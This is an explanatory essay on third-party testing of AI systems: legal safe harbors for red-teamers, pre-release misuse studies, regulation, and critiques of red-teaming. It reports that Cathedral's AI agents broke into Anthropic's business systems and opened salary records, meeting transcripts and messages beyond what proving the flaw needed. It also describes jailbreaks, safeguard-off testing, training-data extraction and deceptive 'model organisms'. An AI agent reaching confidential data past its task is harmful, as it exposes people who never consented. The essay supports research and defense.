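| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, at the company's sole discretion | Little or no detail | No |
| Cohere | Permits adversarial tests if the tester reports the results, but makes no legal promise | Little or no detail | No |
| Google | None | Little or no detail | No |
| Inflection | None | Little or no detail | Yes |
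| Midjourney | None | Little or no detail | Yes |

The authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described the case of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen. He had found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or refund, which can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars. In its terms, the company told anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

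The evidence on the written policies is solid, since anyone could look them up. The claim that these policies deter research is harder to assess, and nobody knows how much research they prevented. The claim is based on informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do such work. Researchers described delayed projects, findings shared only with friends, and a preference for mild tests over ones that might provoke a company. The authors acknowledged that these conversations left out anyone the rules had frightened off, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

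OpenAI was the first of the seven companies to respond. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", though the authors found the wording ambiguous. An open letter asking the other companies to follow drew more than 350 signatures. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), six of the authors wrote that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, although many had pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. They based this on the same review of seven companies.

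Anthropic has since changed its programs but kept the provision that Longpre and colleagues objected to most. In the public bug bounty rules it posted in May 2026, Anthropic says it will "generally presume" that testers who follow the rules are acting in good faith, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether they are. The bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or harmful answers, which testers may report by email. Anthropic also pays for reports about model safety through a separate program, but testers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

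### How a test can become a lawsuit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will write job advertisements that exclude Black applicants. She opens an ordinary account, agrees to the terms, and gets the chatbot to write several. In the United States, she may face three kinds of legal trouble.

She has broken a contract. Its terms include the company's usage policy, which forbids discriminatory output whatever the user wants it for. The company may close her account or take her to court.

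The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, is more frightening. It lets the owner of a computer sue people who enter it without authorization or exceed their authorization, and many violations are also crimes. The company could argue that it had authorized her to use the chatbot only within its terms. Longpre and colleagues granted that the legal analysis is complicated when the "attack" is a prompt. Their examples of people in legal trouble came mainly from traditional security research, but one involved AI. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

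In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy concerns only criminal charges, so a company could still sue our researcher. It also defines the research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", whereas she has found discrimination. Ilona Cohen is chief legal officer of HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of flaws and pay for them. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, published in 2026, she said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

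The third risk comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Copyright covers software, so a company might claim that its chatbot's safeguards are such a lock. Security researchers had already won an exemption, and in 2023 a petitioner asked the Copyright Office for a similar one covering research on bias in AI.

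The government refused the exemption in 2024. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, this was partly because the Copyright Office concluded that several common techniques do not violate section 1201. These include using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. A researcher threatened under section 1201 for one of these alone can cite that conclusion in her defense. But without an exemption, she may still be liable if her test involves breaking encryption for some purpose other than security. The ruling did not change the anti-hacking law. The next regular decision on exemptions is due in 2027.

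Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. This distinction makes less sense for a chatbot, which can do harm by answering an ordinary customer, than it did when most serious software flaws were security holes.

### What a safe harbor promises

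Much of this risk depends on what the company chooses to do, so a promise from the company can remove much of it. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises.

Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It declares the research authorized, and so gives up the argument that the researcher exceeded her authorization. It also waives the terms that forbid the research and promises not to bring a claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

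The second promise is that the company will make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even when the findings may embarrass it. Researchers need this promise because they can lose access even if nobody sues them. A researcher who still loses an account can appeal, and the company will restore it if the research was legitimate.

Testers accept duties in return. They

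- test only the systems that the company has opened to testing;
- avoid harming users, disrupting the service or destroying data;
- do not deliberately look at or use other people's private data, and if they come across any, they stop, report it and delete their copies;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

These duties exclude most of what critics of GPT-4chan and the Zurich experiment condemned, so the two views conflict much less than they seem to. Someone who ran undisclosed bots on a forum would have no protection, because they would be testing on people who never agreed and on a site that the developer does not own.

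However, a company's promise binds only that company. The company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or legalize the generation of material that no one may lawfully produce. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidelines for such cases and, where appropriate, to protect testers by statute.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 as a standard promise for companies to adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant it limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support the researcher if someone else sues. The promise adds to HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor for ordinary security research by also covering tests of a model's behavior, including attempts to get past its safeguards. It applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or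 controls.

HackerOne also objects to the kind of discretion Anthropic reserves. It advises that a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and look to accepted practice if they cannot. The company also should not withdraw protection because of a later disagreement. Longpre and colleagues had asked for much the same legal protections, but the framework offers less protection against bans. A limited exemption from the terms may help a tester who has lost an account, but it does not give her the independent appeal they proposed.

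Companies must choose to adopt the AI version, whereas new programs on the platform get the older one by default. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement or its guidance, though a company that adopts the AI version can display a badge. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers can receive reports through the platform without adopting the AI version. Some companies have widened their own programs, as Adobe did by inviting testers to examine the AI features in its web applications, but that does not amount to adopting the AI version.

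pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) reports that 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29%, had adopted the older safe harbor. The audit comes from the makers of an AI tool that looks for security flaws, who have a commercial interest in the subject and did not publish their data. If the count is about right, most programs had not adopted even the safe harbor available for years, so wide adoption of the AI version was unlikely to be quick.

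### People who only pretend to be researchers

A man caught asking a company's chatbot for help with a poison could say he was testing it. If a claim of research protected him, misuse would become safer for the people the rules are supposed to stop.

Longpre and colleagues answered that a safe harbor protects testers based on their conduct, whatever their job title. In a short version of their case, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they stressed that testers must afterward be able to justify what they did, in court if necessary. A student who reported the flaw and harmed nobody would meet that standard, but a fraudster who collected scam letters and reported nothing would not, even if he worked at a university.

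This answer works well for lawsuits, because courts judge conduct after the event, but less well for account bans. A company watching a suspicious series of prompts has to decide before it can know whether a report will follow. If it waits, a malicious user may get what he wanted. Longpre and colleagues borrowed from work on social media the argument that a safe harbor would enable no more misuse than its absence. That is plausible for the legal promise, since terms of service are unlikely to deter people planning a crime. But closing accounts is itself a safeguard, and a company that hesitates to do it will sometimes give a malicious user more time.

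They therefore suggested that researchers register in advance. A researcher would file a form with her name, institution, account key, topic, timetable and the sensitive subjects she expected to touch. If the company's monitoring later flagged her account, staff would look for the form. Without one, they could suspend her. With one, they would check whether

1. she belonged to a recognized research institution;
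2. the flagged prompts fitted the plan;
3. there was any sign that she had broken the disclosure rules.

If they suspended her anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. The company could also ask her department whether it stood by the work, so an impostor would need to deceive both.

Another proposal would let universities and nonprofits approve the testers. Each institution would receive access keys from the developer, give them to its own researchers and answer for any misuse. Meta had already tried something similar with its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The developer would still choose which institutions to work with, though, and could leave out its harshest critics.

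Both suggestions make impersonation harder by bringing back a kind of permission. An artist like Southen, who works without an institution, would have trouble meeting the first condition on the list, although his is the only suspension that Longpre and colleagues described. It would probably be better to promise not to sue anyone who keeps to the rules, which is a small concession for the company, and to reserve advance protection from bans for people who register. An unregistered tester might still lose an account temporarily, but could appeal and would not have to fear a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues wanted more evidence on the trade-off between wider testing and misuse, and more engagement with the arguments against their proposal.

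Open invitations have another drawback, which has grown since they wrote because AI tools can now produce bug reports faster than people can check them. The makers of pwnkit say the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided to end its bug bounty because of a flood of worthless AI-written reports, some describing code that did not exist. These reports came from careless testers, and a promise not to sue does nothing to stop them. Anthropic now requires testers to validate and demonstrate each flaw, and may close false reports from automated scanners or AI without further investigation.

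### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the agents got in through business software that Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in under 12 hours. Former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier, and investors already valued it at $1.4 billion.

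Anthropic acknowledged the entry but described it as access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. A spokesperson said Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. Anthropic also claimed that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up, which would make the 12 hours less impressive.

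Here, AI agents tested ordinary office software at an AI company. This was not red-teaming of an AI system, so HackerOne's AI safe harbor would not have covered it even if Anthropic had adopted it. The relevant rules are those for security research, which have had much longer to settle but still leave several of the questions open.

One question is who could give permission. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026, assuming they still applied in October, protect people who test "Anthropic's systems". Another company made the software in this case, but the records in it belonged to Anthropic. The rules do provide for rewards when an outside company fixes a flaw in coordination with Anthropic, so Anthropic had expected some reports of this kind. But it could not promise that the supplier would not sue. GitHub, which hosts software projects, partly addresses this problem in its own program. Before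 it shares the substance of a report with an affected third party, it gets that party to commit to taking no legal action against the tester. A third party that finds out some other way could still sue.

The written rules are clearer about how far a tester may go after getting in. Under Anthropic's rules, testers may do no more than they need to prove that a flaw exists. The rules excuse a tester who comes across data by accident, but she must report it and may not keep any of it. One salary record would have proved that the flaw existed. The agents seem to have gone further, given the range of material Cathedral described, though a single entry may have exposed all of it at once. Agents complicate the rule because they can open hundreds of files before a person has looked at the first. If nobody told them to read the salaries, Cathedral might call the access accidental. Accepting that excuse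 would make the rule useless against the fastest testers, so the duty has to fall on whoever starts the agents, who can limit beforehand what they may open.

The employees whose pay and messages were exposed had not agreed to the test. It did reveal a real weakness, and an unnamed official in the Trump administration worried that Chinese hackers might soon follow. Even so, the duties that Longpre and colleagues would place on testers rule out deliberately reading other people's confidential data, however useful the lesson. Cathedral also stood to gain from the publicity. Under the usual definition, the sole purpose of good-faith research is testing and repair, and it is hard to see how a young security company that wants customers could prove it had no other purpose.

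Under its own rules, Anthropic decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith, even though Anthropic is a party to the dispute and has the most to lose from the story. HackerOne would have the two companies try to agree and then consult accepted practice, but it doesn't say who decides if they interpret that practice differently.

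## The view that capable systems must be studied for misuse before release

When an outsider finds a flaw in a deployed system, the public has already been exposed to it. Some researchers therefore hold that developers should study how a capable model could be misused before releasing it, and be prepared to withhold it if they find serious risks.

### The argument

The case has four premises.

1. Releasing a capable model exposes everyone to its misuse, including people who never use it.
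2. Some of the harm that follows cannot be undone.
3. Nobody can tell from a model's design what it could help someone do, so somebody has to test it.
4. Before release, the developer is in the best position to run the tests.

The third premise matters most, because an expensive study would add little if developers could predict a model's dangerous skills from its design. The first two premises are also true of a new bridge, but an engineer can work out from the drawings roughly what load a bridge will bear. Developers train a language model on a great deal of text and then see what it has learned, rather than designing its abilities one by one. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warned that the most advanced models often have abilities their developers did not foresee, so a company could produce a model with dangerous skills without meaning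 to.

Their best example also shows the limits of testing. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved some problems much better when it first wrote out its reasoning. This supports the premise, since nobody had inferred the ability from the model's design. But a misuse study done before GPT-3's release would probably have missed it.

The second premise explains why the study has to come before release. Some harms, such as deaths, cannot be reversed. If all harm were reversible, as when a bank refunds the victim of a scam, a developer could release the model, watch what people did with it and repair the damage.

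Open-weight release strengthens the case because, as Hugging Face found with GPT-4chan, nobody can withdraw the copies that people have downloaded, so dangers need to be found before release. The study also has to cover more, because users can train the model further and remove its refusals. In *What happened when WMD experts tried* (Gaulkin, 2023), John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, said "all bets are off" if a version of GPT-4 without its safety training became public.

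People who accept the other premises often dispute the fourth. Shevlane and colleagues saw "no substitute" for the developer's own tests, given how much its staff can see. But Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that employees may play down risks if they believe the company wants to ship, and Burden worried that findings might be pushed "under the rug". It follows from the premise that the developer has to take part in the study, but not that it should run the study alone or judge the result. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted access for outside researchers and independent audits.

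### From GPT-2 to "extreme risks"

OpenAI made an early attempt at this in 2019. Its language model GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. OpenAI built the model in four sizes and released them one at a time, from the smallest in February, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to the largest in November, with about 1.5 billion.

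In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the delay between releases of GPT-2 let OpenAI study each size of the model before releasing the next, and gave others time to prepare. Four research institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University studied how readily people believed machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI also monitored forums known for organizing disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. Having found no successful misuse, OpenAI released the largest model.

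This outcome cannot show whether the delay prevented any misuse. Would-be abusers may have lost interest while they waited, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to them. A company also learns little about governments and skilled criminals by monitoring forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. A group of students had published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, it could no longer rely on secrecy.

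In May 2022 four Stanford researchers objected to each developer setting its own release policy (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*). They argued that a single careless release could harm everybody, and that companies working separately would each have to discover the same dangers. They wanted access to widen in stages, from trusted colleagues to researchers who apply and then to the public. Each stage would depend on conditions such as the model passing a safety standard and enough time for analysis. A board with members from companies, universities and civil society would review researchers' requests for access. The developer would still make the final decision, but any decision to overrule the board would be public. Two of the four, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated the statement against Kilcher a month later.

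According to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. It eventually had 41, in fields from chemistry and cybersecurity to law and education. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations told Gaulkin that she had spent about ten hours with the model, mostly with a "non-safety" version, to find out whether it was much more dangerous than Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said. No one had rigorously compared its speed with that of other tools, so on this point the exercise produced only expert opinion. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

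Two months later Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed a general scheme for testing whether models could cause extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to test weaker models before training a stronger one, then test the new model during training, before release and afterward. Even a model used only by the company's own engineers might need testing first. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it did not behave as intended. This rule deliberately leaves out how likely misuse is, and much of the criticism of such studies concerns that omission.

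### How a misuse study runs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help people flood shopping sites with fake reviews. The testers first choose which threat and which kind of abuser to study. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers of GPT-2 into three groups: people with few skills and little money, people who can program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded professionals, such as those working for governments. The choice of abuser matters because help that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be useless to a professional. In this case, the testers might pick a small firm with one programmer.

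Next they identify the steps that this actor finds hard. The Frontier Model Forum describes how Anthropic did this for national security threats in 2023. Experts defined the most important threats, the barriers that stop people from carrying them out, and tasks to test whether the model could help someone overcome those barriers. For the review firm, the barrier might be writing thousands of different texts, or it might be opening thousands of accounts that the shopping site accepts. If it is the accounts, a model that writes fluently helps little.

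The testers then try the tasks with the safeguards off, because if the model refuses to write a fake review, they can't judge how good the review would have been. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who used a secure interface without the monitoring that applies to ordinary customers.

The safeguards need to be tested separately. When Microsoft first received GPT-4, more than 20 of its experts explored the model without any protections from Microsoft. More than 50 later tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on it, with the protections in place. They worked in weekly rounds, starting with a list of known risks, and found new ones. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) compare the versions that a tester might receive.

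| Version tested | What a test can show | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | Abilities that later training adds, and the safety of the finished product |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold | The safety of the finished product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether the filters around the model hold as well | Account rules and monitoring that begin only at launch |
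| After release | How the whole product behaves for its users | Anything that harmed users before the test |

A version without safeguards may also lack the later training that makes a model easy to use, and so may do worse on tests than the finished product. A poor score from such a version is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Testers also need to compare the model with existing tools, or they will credit it with help that anyone could have found elsewhere. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students asked chatbots about dangerous pathogens. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers and the press, although it had not tested whether the chatbots did better than a search engine. A study of fake reviews would compare the model with cheap human writers and with programs that shuffle stock phrases.

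Finally, the developer should decide before the tests which result would stop the release. By the time the results arrive, customers may be waiting and a rival may have launched, which can make almost any result seem tolerable. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies to avoid firm promises of release dates for this reason. The limit also needs a safety margin, since users may later get more out of the model than the testers did. Suppose the developer decides that tripling the review firm's output would be unacceptable, and estimates that better prompts and added tools could raise the model's performance by half. It should then stop the release if the tests show a doubling, since 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. If a result is over the limit, the developer can change the training, restrict access or release a weaker version, and then test again.

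### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, presented their framework at a conference on AI ethics in 2024. It divides the question of whether people will misuse a system into three stages. At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether the system can do the harmful task. At the performance stage, they ask how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with the alternatives. At the observed use stage, they look for people who are using the system for that task. GPT-2 and mass-produced spam can illustrate the framework, because Solaiman and colleagues reported something relevant to each stage.

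It was easy to establish that GPT-2 could plausibly write spam, because it wrote coherent paragraphs and spam messages are short. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because when a system fails at a task, testers cannot rule out that a better prompt or an extra tool would have made it succeed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

GPT-2's performance was much less impressive. In 2019 it could not consistently produce convincing messages without a good deal of human checking, which costs money. Suppose a spammer can hire a writer for $2 a message, while each machine draft costs 11 cents, nearly all of it to pay the person who checks it. If one draft in four is usable, a usable message costs 4 × $0.11 = $0.44, much less than the writer charges. If only one in 25 is usable, it costs 25 × $0.11 = $2.75, and hiring the writer is cheaper. So a model can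 be capable of a task without being worth using for it, but a modest gain in reliability can change that, and current models write far more reliably than GPT-2 did.

Researchers can also measure performance by sending the messages. Goldstein and Sastry describe a field experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators replied to the model's letters only a few percent less often. A field experiment like this shows whether such letters pass as genuine better than a laboratory study could. It also raises the problem of consent again, and Goldstein and Sastry think some misuses are unethical to test on the public.

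When OpenAI monitored for misuse of GPT-2, it found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation to suggest that they were building one. Goldstein and Sastry would want to know who was misusing the system, for what, and how often. A company that hosts a model can look for answers in its users' requests, though this somewhat reduces their privacy. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators have to rely on leaked chats, criminal forums and journalism. The cases they find may also differ from the ones they miss, since careless spammers are easier to catch.

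The third stage is a problem for anyone who wants the whole study finished before release, because nobody can observe the public using a model it doesn't have. OpenAI partly got around this with GPT-2 by releasing a small version and watching what people did with it before deciding whether to release a larger one. This works if the larger model is a somewhat better version of the smaller one, but not if an important ability first appears at the larger size, as sometimes happens. The framework also covers only the misuses that somebody has thought of.

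### Building harmful models in closed laboratories

Some researchers train a model to perform a harmful task and measure how good it becomes, because turning off its safeguards does not always reveal everything it could do. Goldstein and Sastry reason that if a model cannot do something even after being trained for it, it is unlikely to do it without that training. This inference depends on the quality of the training, since a careless attempt would fail whatever the model's potential. The exercise is also realistic for a model that its developer plans to release with open weights, because a determined user could train it the same way.

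Other harmful models help researchers build defenses. A group at the University of Texas studied whether it could still recognize GPT-2's writing after the model was trained further on a particular subject. Researchers also make "model organisms", named after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in laboratories. These are models deliberately given a fault, such as a habit of deceiving users, so that researchers can try to detect and remove it.

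Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between following a standard recipe, such as further training an existing model, and inventing a new way to make a model dangerous. They think inventing new methods may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment, and compare it to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. For any model that might prove dangerous, they suggest precautions such as isolated machines, tightly controlled internet access and approval of every change by two people. They also urge caution in sharing the training data and elicitation methods, because these would work for a criminal with a similar model.

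Kilcher's training of GPT-4chan was the milder kind by this standard, since he applied ordinary methods to a public model and public data. But he did not keep the model in the laboratory, which is the condition that matters most to people who defend such work.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring the kind of study described here. Since August 2025 its AI Act has obliged providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies may choose another, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually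 Have?*

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment, using methods the code suggests, such as red-teaming, uplift studies and model organisms. The signatory defines measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. It also reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The tests have to match the abilities of likely abusers, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, so a developer cannot rely on a few questions asked without tools if criminals would use tools and try many times.

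After release, signatories normally give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise no legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow the code's conditions. This promise resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only evaluators the company has accepted.

The main weakness is that the company defines acceptable risk for itself, although it has to justify that definition to the AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand access to a model, fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission calls talks with the companies its "first tool of choice".

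American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, meaning one among the largest in training scale. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law therefore covers some risks from unreleased models. But it sets no level of risk at which a developer must halt a release, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that companies may redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets or security.

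New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that legislators copied the framework requirements from California when they amended the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the release report is due before or at deployment. A company that publishes on launch day gives outsiders no time to challenge its reasoning before the public has the model. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, SB 315. The US government's access to unreleased models began with voluntary agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test major new models before release.

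The New York law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are exempt. GPT-J was trained with a tiny fraction of that number of operations, so the law would not have required Kilcher to assess anything before he released GPT-4chan. California's legislators saw a similar gap in their own law. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), they accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

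## The view that misuse studies mislead or do harm themselves

Critics doubt that a company will learn something true about the danger by studying its models for misuse, as lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento have assumed it will. Some think the studies mainly reassure the public, and others think they test the wrong thing or leave out the comparison that matters. Still others worry that researchers add to the danger when they build harmful models to study them.

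### Security theater

"Security theater" means precautions that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked how far the phrase fits AI red-teaming. They examined public accounts of six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. They also sorted 104 research papers.

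The red-teaming exercises often had vague aims. One looked for risks to national security, but more commonly testers were asked to find "harmful" behavior in general, in the hope that they would try many different things. But some testers who had little time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with clear-cut failures, such as leaking private data.

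The reporting was also patchy. The public saw specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases and never learned the full cost of any exercise. All six exercises found problems, yet no developer decided against releasing its model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to security theater.

The developers responded to the results by proposing or making repairs, but they often described these too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether the problem was fixed. Developers' public response to outside research was weaker. One exception came after researchers got ChatGPT to reveal pieces of its training data. OpenAI made the attack harder, but only once the researchers had published their paper, 90 days after they reported the flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google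 later released models with the same weakness.

Newer surveys find much the same. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported the stage before a test when security professionals agree with the client on goals and limits. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some teams published their instructions in full, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Some of the published instructions did not define a harmful answer. But three people worked on all three of these papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also raises the worry that the practice is "performative", but bases this on earlier research.

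Better independent support comes from Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, who interviewed 17 people in China involved in red-teaming or closely related work. More than half had done it for less than a year. Asked whom the tests protected, they gave answers ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" on one shopping platform. A man at a large social media company said his team worked from a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another had produced fake reports of weather disasters. His managers first thought the reports might work as social media promotion, but later angrily ordered an end to the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. The sample is too small to show how common such interference is.

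Defenders of red-teaming can reply that in all of the 2024 survey's own six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so a test can find a real fault even if its aims are vague and its report is poor.

The DEF CON event was better defined. More than 2,200 people attacked eight models in 50-minute slots, according to *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues. The organizers set 21 specific challenges. One was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, which is clearly a failure, and more than a thousand attempts succeeded. But participants could not look for kinds of flaw that the organizers had not thought of. Friedler and colleagues accept red-teaming as a way to find particular faults, though not as grounds for approving a system.

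Some companies describe red-teaming just as modestly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling it a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated measurement. The charge of theater therefore applies better to what companies and officials claim for the tests than to the tests themselves. Releasing a model also doesn't prove that the company ignored the findings, since it may be right to repair a model and then release it. Companies do sometimes delay or restrict a release. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for some months, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability.

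### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that harm depends mostly on who uses a model and where, so even a well-run test of the model alone usually cannot show whether it is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A user asks for an ordinary office email telling a colleague that a project is due today and that the details are behind a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of refusing phishers, the model would have to refuse everyone who wants an email. Disinformation raises the same problem, because true stories can mislead. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information had 50 times the effect of false information. A propagandist could ask an honest model for an accurate summary and add the misleading context himself.

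They would therefore put most defenses where the attack arrives, such as email filters, lists of malicious websites and systems that detect fake accounts. Safety engineers already think this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that these engineers judge a self-driving car by the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, whereas people who work on the safety of frontier models typically ask what a model can do apart from any particular use.

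Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to make them. They had also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. A developer can still decide to refuse all nude images, which would inconvenience its customers much less than refusing all emails.

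Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. This seems right, and it means there is still much for misuse studies to examine. A model's abilities limit the harm that any user can do with it. For example, no user can get working attack code from a model that cannot write it. Defenders also need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and want red-teamers to provide early warning, even if that means building better attack tools.

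The phishing example is also dated, because it assumes someone who asks a chatbot for text and does the rest himself. An AI agent told to write the email, build the false login page and collect the passwords would see the whole scheme and could refuse. A criminal could still give it only the harmless-looking part of the job, so the objection still partly holds. A developer can learn from a model's abilities what an attacker could attempt, but to estimate how many people would be hurt, the developer also needs to know about the filters, laws and habits that the attacker would run into.

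### Compared with what?

A study can also mislead by failing to compare a model's help with the help criminals already have. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. They designed the steps for open-weight models, but most of the reasoning applies to any release. They worked through two examples, with very different results.

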